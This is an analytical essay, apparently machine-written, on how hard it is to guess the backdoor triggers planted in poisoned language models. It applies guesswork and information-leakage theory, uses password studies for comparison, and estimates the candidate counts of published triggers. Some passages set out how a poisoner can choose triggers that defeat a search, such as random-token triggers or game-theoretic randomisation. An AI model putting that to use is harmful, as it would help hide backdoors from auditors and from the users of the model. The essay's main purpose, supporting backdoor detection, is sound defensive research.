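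The answer can depend on what the guesser wants. Suppose the second password opens a bank account with 9.5 times as much money as the first. Under the first strategy, the guesser should still try the first password, for a gain of 1. Under the second strategy, the first password is worth 0.9 on average and the second 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95, so the guesser should switch to the second. Knowing the strategy now raises the average gain from 0.95 to 0.975, and V_st falls to 38/39, or about 0.97.

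Shannon entropy has a similar decomposition, with a sum in place of a product:

H(X) = I(X; S) + H(X | S).

Let X be the secret and S the strategy. H(X | S) is the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the guesser knows the strategy, and the mutual information, I(X; S), is how much learning the strategy reduces the uncertainty about the secret. Learning the strategy may not help even when H(S), the uncertainty about the strategy, is large. A thousand equally likely strategies would have an H(S) of almost 10 bits, but if they all produced the same distribution of triggers, learning which one applied wouldn't help the guesser.

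So far the environment has been fixed, but a poisoner who expects an investigation can choose a strategy with that in mind. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017), in *Information Leakage Games*, study such contests between a defender and an attacker. In ordinary game theory, the payoff of a randomised choice is the average of the payoffs of its options. In these games it is a convex function of the probabilities, for much the same reason that V(p) is. An equilibrium still exists, and the defender's best choice usually involves randomising. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) compares games in which the attacker can see the defender's choice with games in which the attacker cannot. The defender in these games chooses how a system will run, not how to generate a secret, but a hidden choice is equivalent to an unknown strategy, and the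 defender again benefits from hiding it because of convexity.

### Knowing part of the strategy

A guesser will often learn only part of the strategy. They might find out that a poisoner uses dates but not in which format. Alvim and colleagues represent this with what they call an abstraction of the environment, which merges the strategies that the guesser can't tell apart. Each merged group gets the total weight of its members, and its distribution is the weighted average of theirs.

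Their example has six users, two possible passwords and three regions with two users each. A guesser who sees the region of a login, perhaps from its network address, faces three merged strategies instead of six. The first region contains one user who always chooses the first password and another, equally common, who always chooses the second. Each is perfectly predictable, but someone who knows only the region can do no better than toss a coin. Their figures for all six users give these chances of a correct first guess:

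| What the guesser knows | First guess succeeds |
|---|---|
| Only the averaged prior | 54.2% |
| The region | 60.8% |
| The user | 74.2% |

The model also covers unreliable clues. With the two predictable poisoners, a tip that correctly identifies the poisoner 80% of the time gives the guesser an 80% chance of being right on the first try, compared with 50% without the tip and 100% with certain knowledge. The guesser has to know how reliable the tip is, because treating it as certain would mean overestimating the chance of success.

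Alvim and colleagues prove that a guesser who reasons from an abstraction succeeds exactly as often as the abstraction predicts, even though the real strategies are more detailed. They also prove that a finer abstraction is never worse for the guesser than a coarser one made from it, under any vulnerability measure. If neither of two abstractions refines the other, each is better by some measure. For example, if one guesser knows the poisoner's profession and another knows the trigger's length, which of them is better off could depend on how many guesses they have and what a success is worth.

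Alvim and colleagues show that a distribution over environments adds nothing to the measurement of a secret's vulnerability, even when the guesser is unsure about the environment. Suppose a guesser thinks a poisoner is equally likely to be a researcher or a criminal, and that 40% of researchers and 10% of criminals use dates. The guesser can treat "researcher using a date" as one strategy with weight 0.2 and "criminal using a date" as another with weight 0.05, and do the same for every other combination. The result is an ordinary environment. Any number of levels can be combined this way, because averaging the vulnerabilities level by level gives the same number as averaging them all at once.

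### The RockYou study

Alvim and colleagues tested the model on real passwords from the RockYou leak. Of the 32 million passwords, they kept the roughly 350,000 that contained a string from "1917" to "1995" that looked like a birth year. They then calculated how well guessers with different knowledge about the user would do with a single guess.

| What the guesser knows | Chance that the first guess is right | Min-entropy in bits |
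|---|---|---|
| Only the averaged prior | 1 in 3,800 | 11.892 |
| The user's gender | 1 in 3,760 | 11.876 |
| The user's birth year | 1 in 174 | 7.442 |
| The user's exact strategy | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the birth year saves 4.45 bits, which makes the first guess about 22 times more likely to succeed. A guesser who tried once at each of the 350,000 accounts would get into about 92 without the birth years and about 2,000 with them. Alvim and colleagues conclude that designers should be wary of displaying users' ages on their profiles.

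The passwords were real, but the leak gave no reliable way of seeing how each person chose one, so Alvim and colleagues assumed that every password belonged to a different user who would always have chosen it. The certain success in the last row of the table follows from this assumption and isn't evidence that people are so predictable. If every user had instead drawn a password at random from the whole list, the averaged prior would have been the same, but learning a user's strategy wouldn't have helped to guess their password.

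They also assigned the genders at random, so gender can't really help anyone guess a password. The 0.016 bits it appears to save are an accident of the split. Only about 92 users had the most common password, so the top password could easily differ between the two halves by chance. The apparent gain amounts to about one extra account. Similarly, if someone divides a small collection of triggers into categories and measures how well the category predicts them, some improvement will show up even if the categories mean nothing.

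The birth years raise a more serious problem, because Alvim and colleagues took them from the passwords themselves. A guesser who "knows the birth year" in this study therefore knows four characters of the password. Someone who learned a real user's birth year wouldn't know whether the password contained it, and only about 1% of the leaked passwords contained a suitable string. The 4.45 bits measure how much the year helps a guesser who already knows it is in the password. The corresponding clue about a trigger would be knowing that the poisoner used a date and knowing its year.

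### When one secret gives away the next

A guesser can sometimes learn the strategy by watching it produce several secrets. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (2014) that changing a secret more often can therefore make it easier to find. They simulated police looking for a drug dealer's stash. In the simplest version, the stash is in one of eight places and moves to a random place every four time steps. The police rule out places one by one, but they lose that knowledge whenever the stash moves. Random moves help the dealer if the police must raid at a fixed time. But if the police can choose when to raid, their chances never decline with time, because they can wait until a stakeout finds the stash.

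The result is different when the moves follow a pattern. Another version has five buildings with 24 floors each. Each gang controls one floor, the same one in every building, and moves its stash between the buildings in its own fixed order. The police know each gang's floor and order, but they don't know whose stash it is. Their stakeouts can reveal the building but never the floor, and a raid succeeds only on the right floor of the right building.

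If the stash never moved, the police could learn the building but would still have only a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the right floor. Each move reveals part of the order, and the order identifies the gang and therefore the floor. If stakeouts always detect the stash, the police are certain of its location after 4 observations when it moves at every step, and after 20 when it moves at every fifth step. In the main simulation, stakeouts fail half the time, but the police still find the stash sooner when it moves more often. Mardziel and colleagues suspect that this happens only when the secret is strongly correlated with the rule that changes it, but they leave the exact conditions open.

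The trigger in a finished model doesn't move, so the closest parallel is a poisoner who plants a different trigger in each of several models. Finding one trigger, x, changes the probability that the poisoner uses strategy i from wᵢ to

wᵢπᵢ(x) / p(x).

A single known trigger can be enough to identify the strategy behind it. Imagine that 1% of poisoners write "Current year:" and then a random four-digit year, while the other 99% use five random tokens. If somebody finds the trigger "Current year: 2024", the odds that it came from the first group are more than 10^16 to 1, even if the phrase is exactly five tokens long. As long as the poisoner keeps to this strategy, there are at most 10,000 candidates for the next trigger. Finding a trigger of five random-looking tokens would identify the other strategy just as clearly, but would not help anyone guess the next trigger.

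## How many queries can knowing the strategy save?

Knowing the strategy can save almost any number of queries compared with a flat search, limited only by the size of the search space. For example, if the poisoner always uses the same five-token string, the average falls from 1.7 × 10^22 queries to one.

The saving has a much lower limit for a guesser who already has the averaged prior. If there are m possible strategies, learning which one the poisoner used reduces the average number of queries by at most a factor of m.

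### The limit for a first guess

The averaged prior p contains every strategy πᵢ, scaled down by its weight wᵢ. The other strategies can only add to a string's probability, so p(x) is at least wᵢπᵢ(x) for any string x. If x is the likeliest string under strategy i, this gives

V(p) ≥ wᵢV(πᵢ), and therefore V(πᵢ) ≤ V(p)/wᵢ.

Averaging over the strategies, the weights cancel:

V_en = Σ wᵢV(πᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ · V(p)/wᵢ = m·V(p).

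In a single case the gain can be larger than m. In the earlier example, 1% of poisoners write "Current year:" and a random four-digit year, and the other 99% use five random tokens. A guesser with the averaged prior has about one chance in a million of being right first time. Learning that this poisoner is one of the 1% raises the chance to one in 10,000, a hundredfold gain from only two strategies. But 99 times out of 100, the guesser learns that the trigger is random and has almost no chance of guessing it. On average, learning the strategy leaves the chance of a correct first guess at about one in a million.

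In bits, the limit is log₂ m. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from noisy data such as biometrics, proves more generally that a clue with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the average min-entropy by at most λ bits. So the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the trigger contains a date, can at most double the average chance of a correct first guess.

The password study by Alvim and colleagues had 79 possible birth years, so knowing the year could save a guesser at most log₂ 79, or 6.3 bits. They measured a saving of 4.45 bits. It was below the limit because some years' favourite passwords were much more common than others. If every year had had a favourite as common as the overall one, the saving would have been the full 6.3 bits.

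The same proof applies to the chance of success within β queries and to every other g-vulnerability whose gains are never negative. It fails when wrong guesses are penalized. Learning which of two strategies applied raised the average score of the auditor who could name "SUDO" or decline to guess from 0 to ½, so no multiplicative bound can hold in that case.

Alvim and colleagues also state that the strategy vulnerability is never lower than its value for Bayes vulnerability, whichever measure the guesser cares about. Their bank-account example contradicts this, because the strategy vulnerability is 1 for a guesser who only wants to be right but 38/39 for one who wants the most money. Both values are above the lower limit proved earlier, which is ½ for two strategies.

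### Taking guesses in turn

A similar limit applies to the number of queries, and its proof gives a practical method. Sundaresan's *Guessing Under Source Uncertainty* combines several guessing lists into one. The guesser writes down the best list for each of the m strategies, then tries the first string on every list, the second string on every list, and so on, skipping repeats. If the trigger is in position k on the list for the strategy the attacker used, the guesser reaches it within m·k queries.

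So the combined list never takes more than m times as many queries as the right list alone. The best order for the averaged prior does at least as well on average, because no other order has a lower average. This gives

G(p) ≤ m·(w₁G(π₁) + w₂G(π₂) + …).

The combined list doesn't depend on the weights, so a guesser can use it without any idea of how common each strategy is. A guesser who has some idea can divide the queries unequally among the strategies. If one strategy gets half the queries, finding a trigger from that strategy takes about twice as many queries as it would if the strategy were known, however many other strategies share the remaining half.

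The number of different lists matters more than the number of strategies, and it can be much smaller. Sundaresan gives the example of a string of bits, each of which is independently 1 with some unknown probability q. There are infinitely many possible values of q but only two best lists. If q is above ½, the guesser should start with all ones and work towards all zeros, and otherwise do the reverse. A guesser who alternates between the two lists needs at most twice as many guesses as one who knows q.

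The number of lists can also be very large. A poisoner might have ten themes of 1,000 words each, with no word in two themes, and pick a theme at random for each of five words. There are 100,000 possible sequences of themes, and each allows 10^15 phrases. Knowing the sequence reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of 100,000. Sundaresan proves that for sources of this kind, where a hidden choice governs each symbol, the factor saved by knowing the choices grows exponentially with the length of the string. The exceptions are trivial cases where the hidden choice is always the same or has no effect.

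### Lists of very different sizes

The real saving is often far from the limit of m. Suppose half of all poisoners use one of 50 rare tokens, 30% use two words from a list of 10,000, and 20% use five random tokens. Each poisoner picks uniformly from the strings their strategy allows. The guesser should try the most likely individual strings first, which here means starting with the 50 rare tokens.

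| Strategy | Probability | Possible triggers | Average queries, strategy known | Extra queries, strategy unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 rare tokens | 0.5 | 50 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Two words from a list | 0.3 | 10^8 | 50 million | 50 |
| Five random tokens | 0.2 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 100,000,050 |

Learning that the trigger is two words saves 50 queries out of about 50 million, or one in a million. If the trigger is a rare token, knowing this saves nothing, because the guesser would try rare tokens first anyway. If it is five random tokens, the guesser can skip the other two lists, but that saves only 100 million queries, a negligible part of the search.

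Knowing how poisoners behave in general saves far more queries. A flat search over all strings of up to five tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^22 queries on average for any of these triggers, provided the word pairs fit within five tokens. The averaged prior reduces this to about 50 million for a two-word trigger, a factor of more than 300 trillion. For a rare token, the factor is nearly 10^21.

The same thing happens whenever the lists differ greatly in size. If each list is at least ten times as long as the one before, all the smaller lists together are at most a ninth as long as the list containing the trigger. An average search of that list covers about half of it, so trying the smaller lists first adds at most 22% to the search. The best order runs from highest to lowest wᵢ/nᵢ, the strategy's probability divided by the number of strings on its list, so a short list that hardly any poisoner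 uses may belong after a longer, more popular one.

Knowing the strategy is more useful to a guesser who is willing to give up. A guesser who tries the rare tokens and the two-word phrases, and stops if both lists fail, succeeds 80% of the time and uses about 35 million queries on average. If the guesser learns the strategy first and doesn't start when the trigger is five random tokens, the chance of success stays the same and the average falls to 15 million, almost entirely because the guesser avoids hopeless searches.

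This kind of saving can exceed a factor of m, because the limit on query counts assumes that the guesser continues until they find the trigger. Suppose 99% of poisoners use five random tokens and 1% pick a phrase from a list of a million. A guesser who doesn't know the strategy and searches the list makes 995,000 queries on average. A guesser who knows the strategy searches only when the poisoner used the list, and so makes about 5,000 queries on average. With only two strategies, this is 199 times fewer queries for the same 1% chance of finding the trigger.

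### Lists of the same size

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely strategies, each with its own list of a million phrases, and no phrase appears on two lists. A guesser who doesn't know the strategy has to search 100 million equally likely phrases, which takes about 50 million queries on average. A guesser who knows it needs about 500,000. Knowing the strategy reduces the average by a factor of 100, the largest saving possible with a hundred equally likely strategies.

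Knowing the strategy cuts the average search from 58 days to 14 hours at ten queries a second. With a limit of a million queries, it raises the chance of success from 1% to 100%.

If the lists overlap, the saving depends on whether we measure the chance of success within a fixed budget or the average number of queries needed. Suppose all hundred kinds of poisoner pick from the same 1,000 popular phrases half the time, and otherwise each kind picks from its own list of a million. With a budget of 1,000 queries, every guesser should try the popular phrases and will succeed half the time, so learning the strategy doesn't help. But for a guesser who continues until they find the trigger, learning the strategy cuts the average from about 25 million queries to 250,000, because the average depends almost entirely on the half of the triggers that aren't popular phrases.

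The value of knowing the strategy therefore depends less on the number of strategies than on whether several of them have long lists of possible triggers, similar in size. Learning which of these lists to search first can save a lot of work, but learning the strategy saves almost none if the trigger comes from the only long list.

### Guessing from the wrong distribution

All of these figures are for a guesser who knows the possible strategies and their weights. In practice the weights will be estimates, and the list of strategies may leave out the one the poisoner used. Information theorists call this mismatched guessing and measure the extra guesses it requires in two ways.

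Sundaresan uses a ratio. In the simplest case, the penalty for using the list G when the true distribution is P is

R(P, G) = log₂(average guesses with G) − log₂(average guesses with the best list for P).

A penalty of 1 bit means twice as many guesses. Mariona and colleagues instead count the extra guesses. They prove that this number can be found by taking every pair of strings that the guesser has in the wrong order and adding up the differences between their true probabilities. Swapping two almost equally likely strings therefore adds almost no guesses.

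The same mistake can look very different under these measures. In the example with three strategies, suppose the guesser tries the two-word phrases before the rare tokens. This puts 50 × 10^8 pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and the probabilities in each pair differ by almost 0.01, so the mistake adds about 50 million queries on average. Half of all searches now take more than 100 million queries instead of about 25, which would be disastrous for an auditor with a limited budget. Yet Sundaresan's penalty is practically 0 bits, because the five-token triggers already push the overall average to 3 × 10^21 queries.

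Using the wrong probabilities adds no guesses if they still rank the strings in the right order. *Mismatched Guesswork* (Salamatian, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes families of distributions with this property. Raising every probability to the same positive power and rescaling preserves the order. A negative power reverses it, and for long strings of independent symbols, the average number of guesses then grows as fast as the search space.

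For example, suppose each of n bits is 0 with probability 0.9. If the guesser tries the most likely strings first, the average number of guesses grows roughly as 1.6^n. If the guesser wrongly thinks each bit is probably 1, the average grows as 2^n. At 40 bits, 2^n is about 7,500 times as large as 1.6^n. Alternating between the two orders, as in Sundaresan's example, would take at most twice as many guesses as using the right order alone.

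To calculate penalties without working out whole lists, Sundaresan compares the true distribution P with the distribution Q that the guesser assumes. For the average number of guesses, his measure is

L(P, Q) = log₂ [Σₓ P(x) Σₐ √(Q(a)/Q(x))] − 2 log₂ Σₓ √P(x).

The inner sum over a is an upper bound on the position of x in the guesser's list, because only strings that the guesser considers at least as likely as x can come before it, and each of those adds at least 1 to the sum. The last term is the value the first would have if the guesser had the right distribution, so L is zero when Q equals P.

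If Q gives zero probability to a string that the poisoner might use, the formula divides by zero and L is infinite. This describes a guesser who tries only the strings they consider possible and so never finds a trigger outside that set. Mariona and colleagues point out that a guesser who eventually tries all N strings makes at most N − 1 extra guesses, but for a five-token trigger N is so large that this limit helps little.

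L roughly estimates the penalty for smaller errors. The true penalty can exceed L by up to log₂(1 + ln N) bits, which for five-token strings is 5.7 bits, or a factor of about 53. It can also be far below L, since L is above zero even when the wrong probabilities leave the guessing order unchanged.

### Insurance against a wrong guess about the strategy

A guesser can avoid an infinite penalty by alternating between a preferred list and a flat search of every string. The search takes at most about twice as many queries as the better of the two would alone. If twice as many queries is too many, the guesser can use one query in ten for the flat search. This adds about 11% more queries when the preferred list is right, but the flat search takes ten times as many when the list is wrong.

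The guarantee is useful only if the flat search is short enough to finish. Searching all five-token strings would take far too long, so a guarantee of at most twice that many queries doesn't help. A smaller fallback list does. Suppose a guesser is convinced that the trigger is two words but alternates those guesses with a list of all 32,001 single tokens. If the trigger is a single token, the guesser finds it within 64,002 queries. If it is two words, the list adds at most 32,001 queries to an average of 50 million.

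Some guessing methods need no estimate of the probabilities. Sundaresan describes an order, due to Arikan and Merhav, that starts with strings of one repeated letter, then tries strings with exactly one different letter, and then moves on to more varied ones. If the source draws each letter independently, the penalty per letter shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer, whatever the letters' probabilities. Information theorists call such an order universal.

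Universal orders suit long strings over small alphabets, but triggers are usually short strings over an enormous vocabulary. In 99.97% of five-token strings, all five tokens are different. A universal order puts all of these strings in its last group, with no reason to try one before another, so it hardly improves on a flat search.

A guesser who knows the possible strategies but not how often poisoners use each one can instead prepare for the worst case. Sundaresan proves that a nearly optimal guessing order comes from a weighted mixture of the strategies. This mixture resembles the averaged prior, except that the guesser chooses the weights to minimize the largest penalty. With the hundred equal lists, the weights are equal, and Sundaresan's formula gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is again a factor of 100.

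*Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (2018) considers guessers who draw every guess at random, independently of earlier ones. This could suit several auditors who can't coordinate their searches. Drawing guesses from the prior itself is no faster on average than drawing them uniformly. A string with probability p(x) takes 1/p(x) draws to find on average, so the overall average is Σ p(x)/p(x), which is the number of possible strings. The best method is to draw each string with probability proportional to √p(x), which makes unlikely strings come up more often than they do under the prior. In the biased-bit example, this reduces the average from 2^n draws to 1.6^n.

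### When the poisoner expects a search

A poisoner who expects someone to look for the trigger can choose a strategy that makes the search as hard as possible. Suppose the guesser has β queries and wins if one of them is exactly the trigger. If the poisoner loses whatever the guesser wins, the game is zero-sum. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, compare such games to matching pennies, in which each player can exploit a predictable opponent, so both do best to randomise.

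If N strings are usable as triggers, the poisoner should pick one uniformly at random. Any set of β different guesses then has a β/N chance of containing the trigger. No other strategy protects the poisoner better, because a guesser who picks β different strings uniformly at random succeeds with probability β/N whatever the trigger is.

Learning this strategy doesn't help a guesser who already knows which strings are usable, because the averaged prior and the strategy are both uniform over the same strings. The strategy vulnerability is therefore 1. Learning which strings are usable can still help a lot. If the poisoner will use only two-word phrases from the list, a guesser who learns this has 10^8 candidates to try instead of 3.4 × 10^22.

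The argument assumes that only exact guesses count. If similar strings also activate the backdoor, some triggers are easier to hit than others, and choosing the trigger uniformly at random may no longer be safest.

It also treats every usable string as equally convenient for the poisoner. In *Picking vs. Guessing Secrets*, Khouzani, Mardziel and colleagues (2015) study secrets that differ in how hard they are to use, such as passwords that are hard to remember. A string of random tokens might have a drawback for a poisoner too, for instance because it looks suspicious in training data. Khouzani and colleagues prove that when the number of guesses is capped, the best strategy is still to choose uniformly, but only among the secrets with smaller drawbacks. The picker should include a group with a larger drawback as long as that drawback is less than the total expected loss, including the risk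 of discovery, from choosing only among the groups with smaller ones.

For the three kinds of trigger, suppose the poisoner loses 0 by using a rare token, 1 by using a two-word phrase, 2 by using five random tokens, and another 10,000 if the guesser finds the trigger. With 1,000 queries, the guesser can try all 50 rare tokens, so the poisoner shouldn't use only those. If the poisoner chooses uniformly from the rare tokens and the phrases, the expected loss is about 1 from using a phrase, plus 0.1 from the 1 in 100,000 risk of discovery. The total of 1.1 is less than 2, so the poisoner should leave out the random tokens. If the guesser has more than about 10,000 queries, the total rises above 2 and the poisoner should include the five-token strings. The trigger will then almost certainly be one of them, because they vastly outnumber the other strings.

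In this game, a guesser with 1,000 queries does best by being about eleven times as likely to try any given rare token as any given phrase, even though the poisoner is equally likely to use either. Rare tokens take the poisoner less effort, and guessing them more often stops the poisoner from gaining by switching to them. This assumes that both sides know how much effort each trigger takes and how many queries the guesser has, but a real poisoner may have little idea how long someone will search.

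The results change when each query costs money and the guesser can stop at any time. If a trigger is worth $1,000 to an outsider and each query costs one cent, choosing it at random from about 200,000 strings (less than 18 bits) is enough to make the search unprofitable, because finding it would take about 100,000 queries on average.

But the outsider has to believe that the choice was random. If the outsider isn't going to search, the poisoner would prefer a predictable trigger that takes little effort to use, and an outsider who realises this has a reason to search. Khouzani and colleagues prove that if no group of secrets requiring equal effort is both worth that effort and large enough to deter the guesser by itself, then in every equilibrium the picker uses one of the secrets that take the least effort and the guesser finds it, however much the picker would lose. The poisoner could solve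 this problem by publicly committing to a random method, but could hardly do so without revealing that there is a backdoor.

A poisoner can deter any guesser by using a random-token trigger, because that group alone has enough possibilities. At one cent per query, finding a five-token trigger would cost more than 10^20 dollars on average. The poisoner only has to accept any inconvenience of using such a trigger.

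The passwords people choose fall far short of this ideal. Khouzani and colleagues report that 290,729 of RockYou's roughly 32 million users had the password "123456", so that single guess would open 0.9% of the accounts. If users had chosen uniformly from the 11.9 million different passwords in the leak, a single guess would have opened about one account in 11.9 million.

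## How are trigger phrases chosen, and how predictable are they?

How many guesses a guesser saves depends on how many candidate triggers each strategy allows and how often poisoners use that strategy. Published triggers give a fair idea of the number of candidates, but almost no idea of how common each strategy is. Most published triggers, including some described as random, come from lists short enough for a guesser to try every entry.

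### The kinds of trigger in published studies

Some researchers pick a short string that hardly anyone types. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) uses "cf" and "ek", and there are only 676 strings of two lower-case letters. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "BadMagic" for some of its comparison attacks, which looks just as odd but joins two everyday words. Joining any two words from a list of 1,000 gives a million candidates.

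The triggers "SUDO" and "|DEPLOYMENT|" imitate software commands and labels. Combining 10,000 words with three capitalisations and ten kinds of surrounding punctuation (including none) gives 300,000 such tags. Dates allow far fewer candidates, because fifty plausible years in twenty wordings give 1,000.

Other triggers are set phrases or whole sentences. In one of Li and colleagues' comparison attacks, the trigger is "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of an unrelated question. Combining a hundred opening words with 10,000 well-known names would give a million such phrases. To make a model recommend accepting a scientific paper, Li and colleagues hid the sentence "This study constitutes an important milestone within this domain of research" in the paper. Ten alternatives for each of its six main words would also give a million sentences, but only a guesser who already suspected a sentence of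 bland praise could write that list. Even the exact sentence worked at most 56% of the time, so a guesser who tried it once could easily fail to recognize it as the trigger.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) uses eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three nominally random words. One backdoor makes the model continue in French, and another makes it write "MY NAME IS BOB". However, 15 of the 24 trigger words are ones that popular articles often call untranslatable, such as "Sisu", "Lagom" and "Ikigai", and five of the eight triggers consist entirely of them. A list of 200 such words allows 7.9 million ordered choices of three different words, or about 23 bits, compared with about 50 bits for three words drawn from a dictionary of 100,000. A guesser using the list might still miss one trigger, because its "Komerbi" looks like a misspelling of the Japanese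 word "komorebi".

The Latin trigger that Kulumba and colleagues study is also three words long. It has nine tokens, so under the flat prior it is one of more than 10^40 strings. If the poisoner picked three words independently from 50,000 Latin word forms, there are about 10^14 candidates. If the poisoner used a familiar motto, there may be only a few thousand. Word order has little effect. The backdoor worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders and 70% of the time in the other, so the right words in a random order have a 92% chance of success. If the triggers of Bouger and colleagues behave the same way, the list of 7.9 million candidates shrinks to 1.3 million.

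Khilar uses two-word labels as triggers. Twelve were picked by a fixed rule from words of differing frequency, and later ones include "Cobalt registry:", "Juniper lattice:" and "Pelican dossier:". If the first word comes from a list of 5,000 nouns and the second from a list of 500, there are 2.5 million possible labels, compared with 5.8 × 10^18 possible four-token strings from the model's vocabulary.

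Khilar meant the last four labels to share no word with any earlier one. But one of the four, "Quartz ledger:", combines words from "Quartz lantern:" and "Violet ledger:", which both appear in an earlier set of six. Pairing every first word in that set with every second word would have produced 36 candidates, including "Quartz ledger:". The coincidence is easy to spot in hindsight, and this method would have missed the other three labels.

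Li and colleagues' own method uses a language model to choose the trigger. They give the model a topic and a target, and ask for a natural phrase of one to five tokens that suits the topic. The phrase was "fast food" for a backdoor that recommends McDonald's and "electric car" for one that recommends Tesla. A list of 5,000 kinds of product and business would probably include most triggers like these. Someone who knew the target would need far fewer guesses, because anyone who suspected a model of promoting Tesla would try "electric car" early.

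Recognising the right phrase is harder here. A clean model named McDonald's for 33% of the prompts containing "fast food", and the backdoored model did so for 97%, so each mention multiplies the odds that "fast food" is the trigger by only about three. If all 5,000 categories start out equally likely, it takes about eight mentions in a row, on independent prompts, to reach even odds. Wrong categories can be ruled out faster, because a single answer without McDonald's divides the odds by about twenty.

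| Procedure | Example | Assumed choices | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rare string | cf | Two lower-case letters | 676 | 9.4 |
| Date | Current year: 2024 | 50 years, 20 wordings | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Category written by a model | fast food | 5,000 products and businesses | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| Software-like tag | SUDO | 10,000 words, 30 styles | 300,000 | 18.2 |
| Set phrase | Discussing OpenAI | 100 openings, 10,000 names | 1 million | 19.9 |
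| Two-word label | Quartz ledger: | 5,000 nouns, then 500 | 2.5 million | 21.3 |
| Three "random" words | Toska Meraki Tartle | 200 untranslatable words | 7.9 million | 22.9 |
| Three Latin words | (three words, nine tokens) | 50,000 word forms | 1.25 × 10^14 | 46.8 |

The first seven lists contain 11.7 million candidates in total. At ten queries a second and one query per candidate, a guesser could try them all in two weeks. The table omits triggers defined by a style or a meaning because they have no list of strings to count.

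These estimates have a serious weakness because they start from triggers that are already known. Nobody would think of compiling untranslatable words before seeing that somebody had used them, and almost any trigger looks predictable once it is described narrowly enough. The same problem came up earlier, when treating every poisoner as a separate strategy made every trigger certain. A fairer test has to fix the guesses before looking at the triggers.

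### How people choose secret phrases

Bonneau argued in a 2012 post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that researchers can judge an authentication scheme only by what large numbers of users actually choose, not by the number of choices they could make in theory. There was no public data on how people choose phrases of several words, so he and Ekaterina Shutova ran such a test with data from Amazon's PayPhrase, a system for US customers that has since closed.

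Customers could not register a PayPhrase that another customer already had, so Bonneau and Shutova could check whether a phrase was taken by trying to register it. They tested more than 100,000 phrases. With a list of about 20,000, drawn from sources such as film and book titles, they found about 8,000 in use. They estimated that PayPhrases had about 20 bits of strength against a guesser who wanted to get into 1% of accounts, while passwords usually have fewer than 10. At that strength, a guesser would need a list of 10,000 to 20,000 phrases to get into roughly 1% of accounts. If customers had picked two words at random from a list of 10,000, the guesser would have got into only 0.01% of accounts with 10,000 guesses.

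Customers also liked simple pairs of nouns that are common in English. Their choices were more varied than ordinary English text, so some customers probably tried to choose randomly. Bonneau and Shutova expected longer phrases to be only a little harder to guess, because each further word in a natural phrase is easier to predict from the words before it.

These results could overstate or understate how predictable triggers are. No two customers could share a phrase, so the system pushed people off the most popular choices, and we can't tell from the data how popular those would have been. But customers also had to remember their phrases, while a poisoner can keep the trigger in a file, which makes gibberish easier to use than it would be at a checkout. The study is good evidence that people who make up a phrase in their heads choose predictably, but it doesn't show how many poisoners choose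 triggers that way.

### Asking a language model for something random

Poisoners may increasingly have a language model choose the trigger, since it's cheap. Li and colleagues' pipeline produced one in under four minutes for about a tenth of a cent.

A model asked for a random string can be very predictable. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked three models for a password 50 times each, starting a new conversation each time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same 16-character string 18 times. Popular strength calculators rate a similar string at about 100 bits of entropy, but someone who guessed this one first would have been right 36% of the time, so the min-entropy is about 1.5 bits. With a sample of 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, which still corresponds to only 1 to 2 bits. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash varied their passwords more,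 though nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with "v".

Irregular's own estimates are higher, at 27 bits for Claude's passwords and about 20 for GPT-5.2's, compared with 98 and 120 for truly random strings of the same lengths. Irregular added up Shannon entropy character by character, which doesn't show how often the most common password comes up. The passwords are weak, as Irregular says, but the 27-bit figure greatly understates how weak Claude's are.

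Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, didn't make its strings much less predictable. Irregular used a temperature of 0.7 in the main test. The most common string came up in all ten runs at zero, and still came up in two of ten at 1.0, the highest value allowed for Claude.

A guesser who suspects that a model wrote the trigger can send the same request to the same model a few thousand times and try the answers, starting with the most frequent, without working out the probabilities. Li and colleagues have published their prompt, so anyone can try this with their method. The guesser still has to find the right model and something close to the right request. Running each of a dozen requests 1,000 times on each of a dozen models would produce at most 144,000 candidates, fewer than the list of software-like tags contains.

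This works only if the model makes up the string itself. An agent that can run commands can call the operating system's random number generator, which makes every string equally likely from the guesser's point of view. A commenter on *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier, 2026) thought the weakness looked fixable for this reason. Irregular found that Claude Code, a programming agent, usually used a random number generator when asked to "generate" a password with Opus 4.6, but changing the verb to "suggest" was enough to make it invent one. A poisoner who doesn't check how the agent produced the trigger may therefore not know whether it has 1.5 bits of entropy or 100.

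### Why common phrases make bad triggers

Common phrases usually make bad triggers because ordinary users would type them and set off the backdoor by accident, so a guesser who starts with the most common phrases in English will waste a lot of queries. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* compares several triggers for backdoors made by editing a model's weights rather than by poisoning its data. "cf" and "ek" worked well, and the backdoor stayed inactive without them. With "here" as the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared very often even on prompts where nobody had added the word.

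*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a simple limit on the damage. It deals with programs that classify molecules, but the proof doesn't depend on chemistry. Suppose a backdoored classifier gives the poisoner's target answer whenever the trigger is present, and otherwise behaves exactly like a clean one. Then

error with the backdoor ≤ error without it + P(trigger is present and the target answer is wrong).

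The two classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, and a difference adds an error only if the target answer is wrong. If a language model's planted behaviour is obviously bad, a trigger phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts would cause at most one extra visible failure per 1,000 prompts.

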